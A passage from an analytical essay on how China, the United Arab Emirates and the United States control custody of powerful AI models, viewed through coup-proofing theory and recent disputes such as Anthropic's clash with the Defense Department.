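Most of the evidence suggests that China's controls reflect an ordinary division of labor among ministries and that the leadership designed them with foreigners in mind. The commerce ministry handles exports because it always has, the planning agency handles investment, and immigration officers handle borders. Each controls a way out of the country, but none controls a component that another Chinese agency needs to run a model.

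Officials give similar reasons. The commerce ministry's spokesperson spoke of keeping dangerous tools from "non-state actors or malicious entities" who might attack critical infrastructure, the defense industry or government systems, and said that the revision was not aimed at any country. In Xinhua's *三部门负责人就《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》答记者问* (2026), the officials responsible for the exit rules mention people who go abroad and illegally transfer technology there. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) more bluntly describes the proposal as China's latest move to limit transfers of tools that it considers vital to its competition with Washington. Two of Reuters's sources said that Chinese authorities also feared the United States would use Anthropic's Mythos, a model built for cybersecurity work, to exploit flaws in Chinese software.

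Official explanations can't settle the motive for the controls, because a leader who feared his generals would not say so publicly. What the controls allow is better evidence. If China's leaders saw AI as a weapon for plotters, they would restrict which Chinese institutions could run a strong model, but they have let the army seek to buy four. They keep nearly all their warheads in storage, away from the missile crews, so they know how to separate a capability from its users. They apparently have not thought this worth doing for AI, or have not yet got round to it.

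Webster thinks Chinese officials are calm about domestic threats, such as dissidents using open models to organize, because they are confident, and probably right, that they have the Chinese internet under control. Anyone who tried to reach a large audience would have to pass identity checks on platforms that the state watches closely. Developers also build some political restrictions into the weights, and the hardware to run the best models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars.

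That argument works for dissidents but much less well for military officers planning a coup. Such an officer does not need to reach the public until the day of the coup, and he needs the model to serve only a dozen people. He may already have servers that the army paid for, on a network that civilian censors do not monitor. Webster was not writing about coups, and nothing he says shows that Chinese leaders have considered this danger and dismissed it.

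The travel rules are one of two places where coup-proofing could be an unstated motive. A state that can stop a chief engineer's children from leaving the country has strong leverage over the engineer, and rulers have long kept the families of powerful subordinates close. But as far as has been reported, the rules cover scientists and executives in AI and chip firms, who have no troops and whose likely offence is leaving with what they know.

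The other group consists of agents built for defense and core government affairs, which the proposal would ban from export. A plotter would want these systems most, and the public record does not show who keeps their weights, who runs their machines or whether the army can use them without another body's consent. If China divides control of any AI systems among rival agencies, it probably does so with these. Good evidence would be a rule making the army run them in someone else's data center or an order to deposit their weights with the Ministry of State Security, but no such rule or order is public.

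Whatever their purpose, the controls have given the commerce ministry a register of who is sending which technology to whom, and other agencies have lists of key people. A future leader who decided to divide control at home could start with these records. By then, however, the center would already have let the best open models spread through its own armed forces for years.

### The United Arab Emirates: everything in the family

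By contrast, the United Arab Emirates has concentrated control of AI largely under the president's brother, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. He is the national security adviser and has also chaired G42, the country's main AI company, whose group builds and operates data centers and has developed language models. A state-funded research institute in Abu Dhabi trains another family of models, Falcon, and has published many of them.

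This is an old answer to the guardianship dilemma. The rulers Quinlivan studied also put relatives in the posts most critical to a coup, and running the national data centers has become such a post. The ruler avoids the delays and vetoes of divided control, because one man can settle disputes between the security services and the engineers, but the ruler also depends heavily on that man. If brothers in a ruling family quarrel, the one with the intelligence briefings, the chips and the local models has a considerable advantage.

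The United States has a partial check on him because the most advanced chips come from American companies and need American export approval. In May 2025, G42 and several American firms, including OpenAI and NVIDIA, announced a very large computing project in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE. An American developer that serves its models from such a site can keep control of the weights, much as in the confidential-computing designs described earlier. So the Emirates have something like split custody of foreign models, with the other holder in another country. A nervous ruler might like a foreign custodian because it has no stake in palace rivalries and can't easily join a plot. But the arrangement would also let a foreign government weaken his AI in a dispute over something else, and the check doesn't apply to models like Falcon that anyone can download.

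### The United States: separate holders who quarrel

American companies keep the weights of their best models closed, which gives them more bargaining power than Chinese developers have. The state has to ask these companies for their models, and it has done so in quite different ways.

The US government has its own copy of an OpenAI model at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there, for scientists from Los Alamos and the two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. It delivered the weights later that year, and the laboratory moved the machine to a classified network. The laboratory already had the chips and the researchers, so the delivery gave it everything it needed to run the model itself. OpenAI could still decide whether to supply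 a newer model, and its contract still applied, but neither lets it shut down the copy at Los Alamos. The arrangement works because the government trusts its own laboratory and OpenAI trusts the government not to misuse the weights, but it offers no protection against a disloyal laboratory.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department shows what happens when the trust breaks down. Anthropic supplied its model Claude for use on classified networks under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27, 2026 to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic's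 chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, saying that the two threats contradicted each other because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Defense Department and some others six months to phase them out, and Hegseth went ahead with the supply-chain label. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified networks the same night. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while reviewing it.

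Anthropic's refusal did not shut down the copy of Claude already running on the military's classified systems, and the company stated in court that it had no means of shutting down or altering it. It could withhold permission, future versions and the help of its engineers. The six-month phase-out suggests that these had some value to the department, which would not have needed that long if it could have replaced Claude overnight. But a rival supplier was available within hours, and that was probably the government's strongest bargaining advantage. As in the earlier bargaining example, a supplier loses much of its power when rivals can do the same job.

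In June 2026 the government showed that it could stop a model without possessing any part of it. According to Reuters, the Trump administration ordered that foreign nationals have no access to Fable and Mythos, then Anthropic's most advanced models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. By early July the government had lifted the controls on Fable after new safeguards, but only some "trusted" American organizations could use Mythos.

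The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. Officials had no key or switch to cut off access themselves, and penalties for ignoring the order would have come too late to stop a coup. Officials wanted to exclude only foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell them apart. A custodian in the ruler's scheme would face the same problem during a coup if he knew that some army officers were disloyal but could not tell which requests were theirs. He could either leave the model running for the plotters or also cut off the officers trying to stop them.

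### When an autocrat meets a refusal

Anthropic could say no to the government because it could go to court, it had other customers, and its staff could speak in public. An American president can punish such a company, but a judge may stop him, at least for a while. A Chinese developer has few of these protections. The state can stop its founder at the airport without giving a reason, refuse to let his family travel, block foreign investors and undo a completed sale. The Next Web calls the passport rule an informal exit ban without judicial review. After what happened to Manus, a Chinese founder is unlikely to resist the state over terms of use.

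Pressure of this kind gradually harms the state. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that ambitious Chinese specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before they are important enough to be put on a list. The Next Web expects the restrictions to become harder to enforce as they spread from a few DeepSeek employees to several thousand researchers. Those who stay can also comply reluctantly. An engineer who is afraid to refuse the army can take three months over a one-month job, or send the second-best model without mentioning the best one.

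An autocrat would also find it hard to use a firm as one of his custodians, because he needs it to refuse some people but never him. A firm that cannot resist the ruler probably cannot resist a general who arrives with soldiers and a document that appears to carry the ruler's signature. Its managers have learned to obey whoever speaks for the state, and they may not know who that is during a coup.
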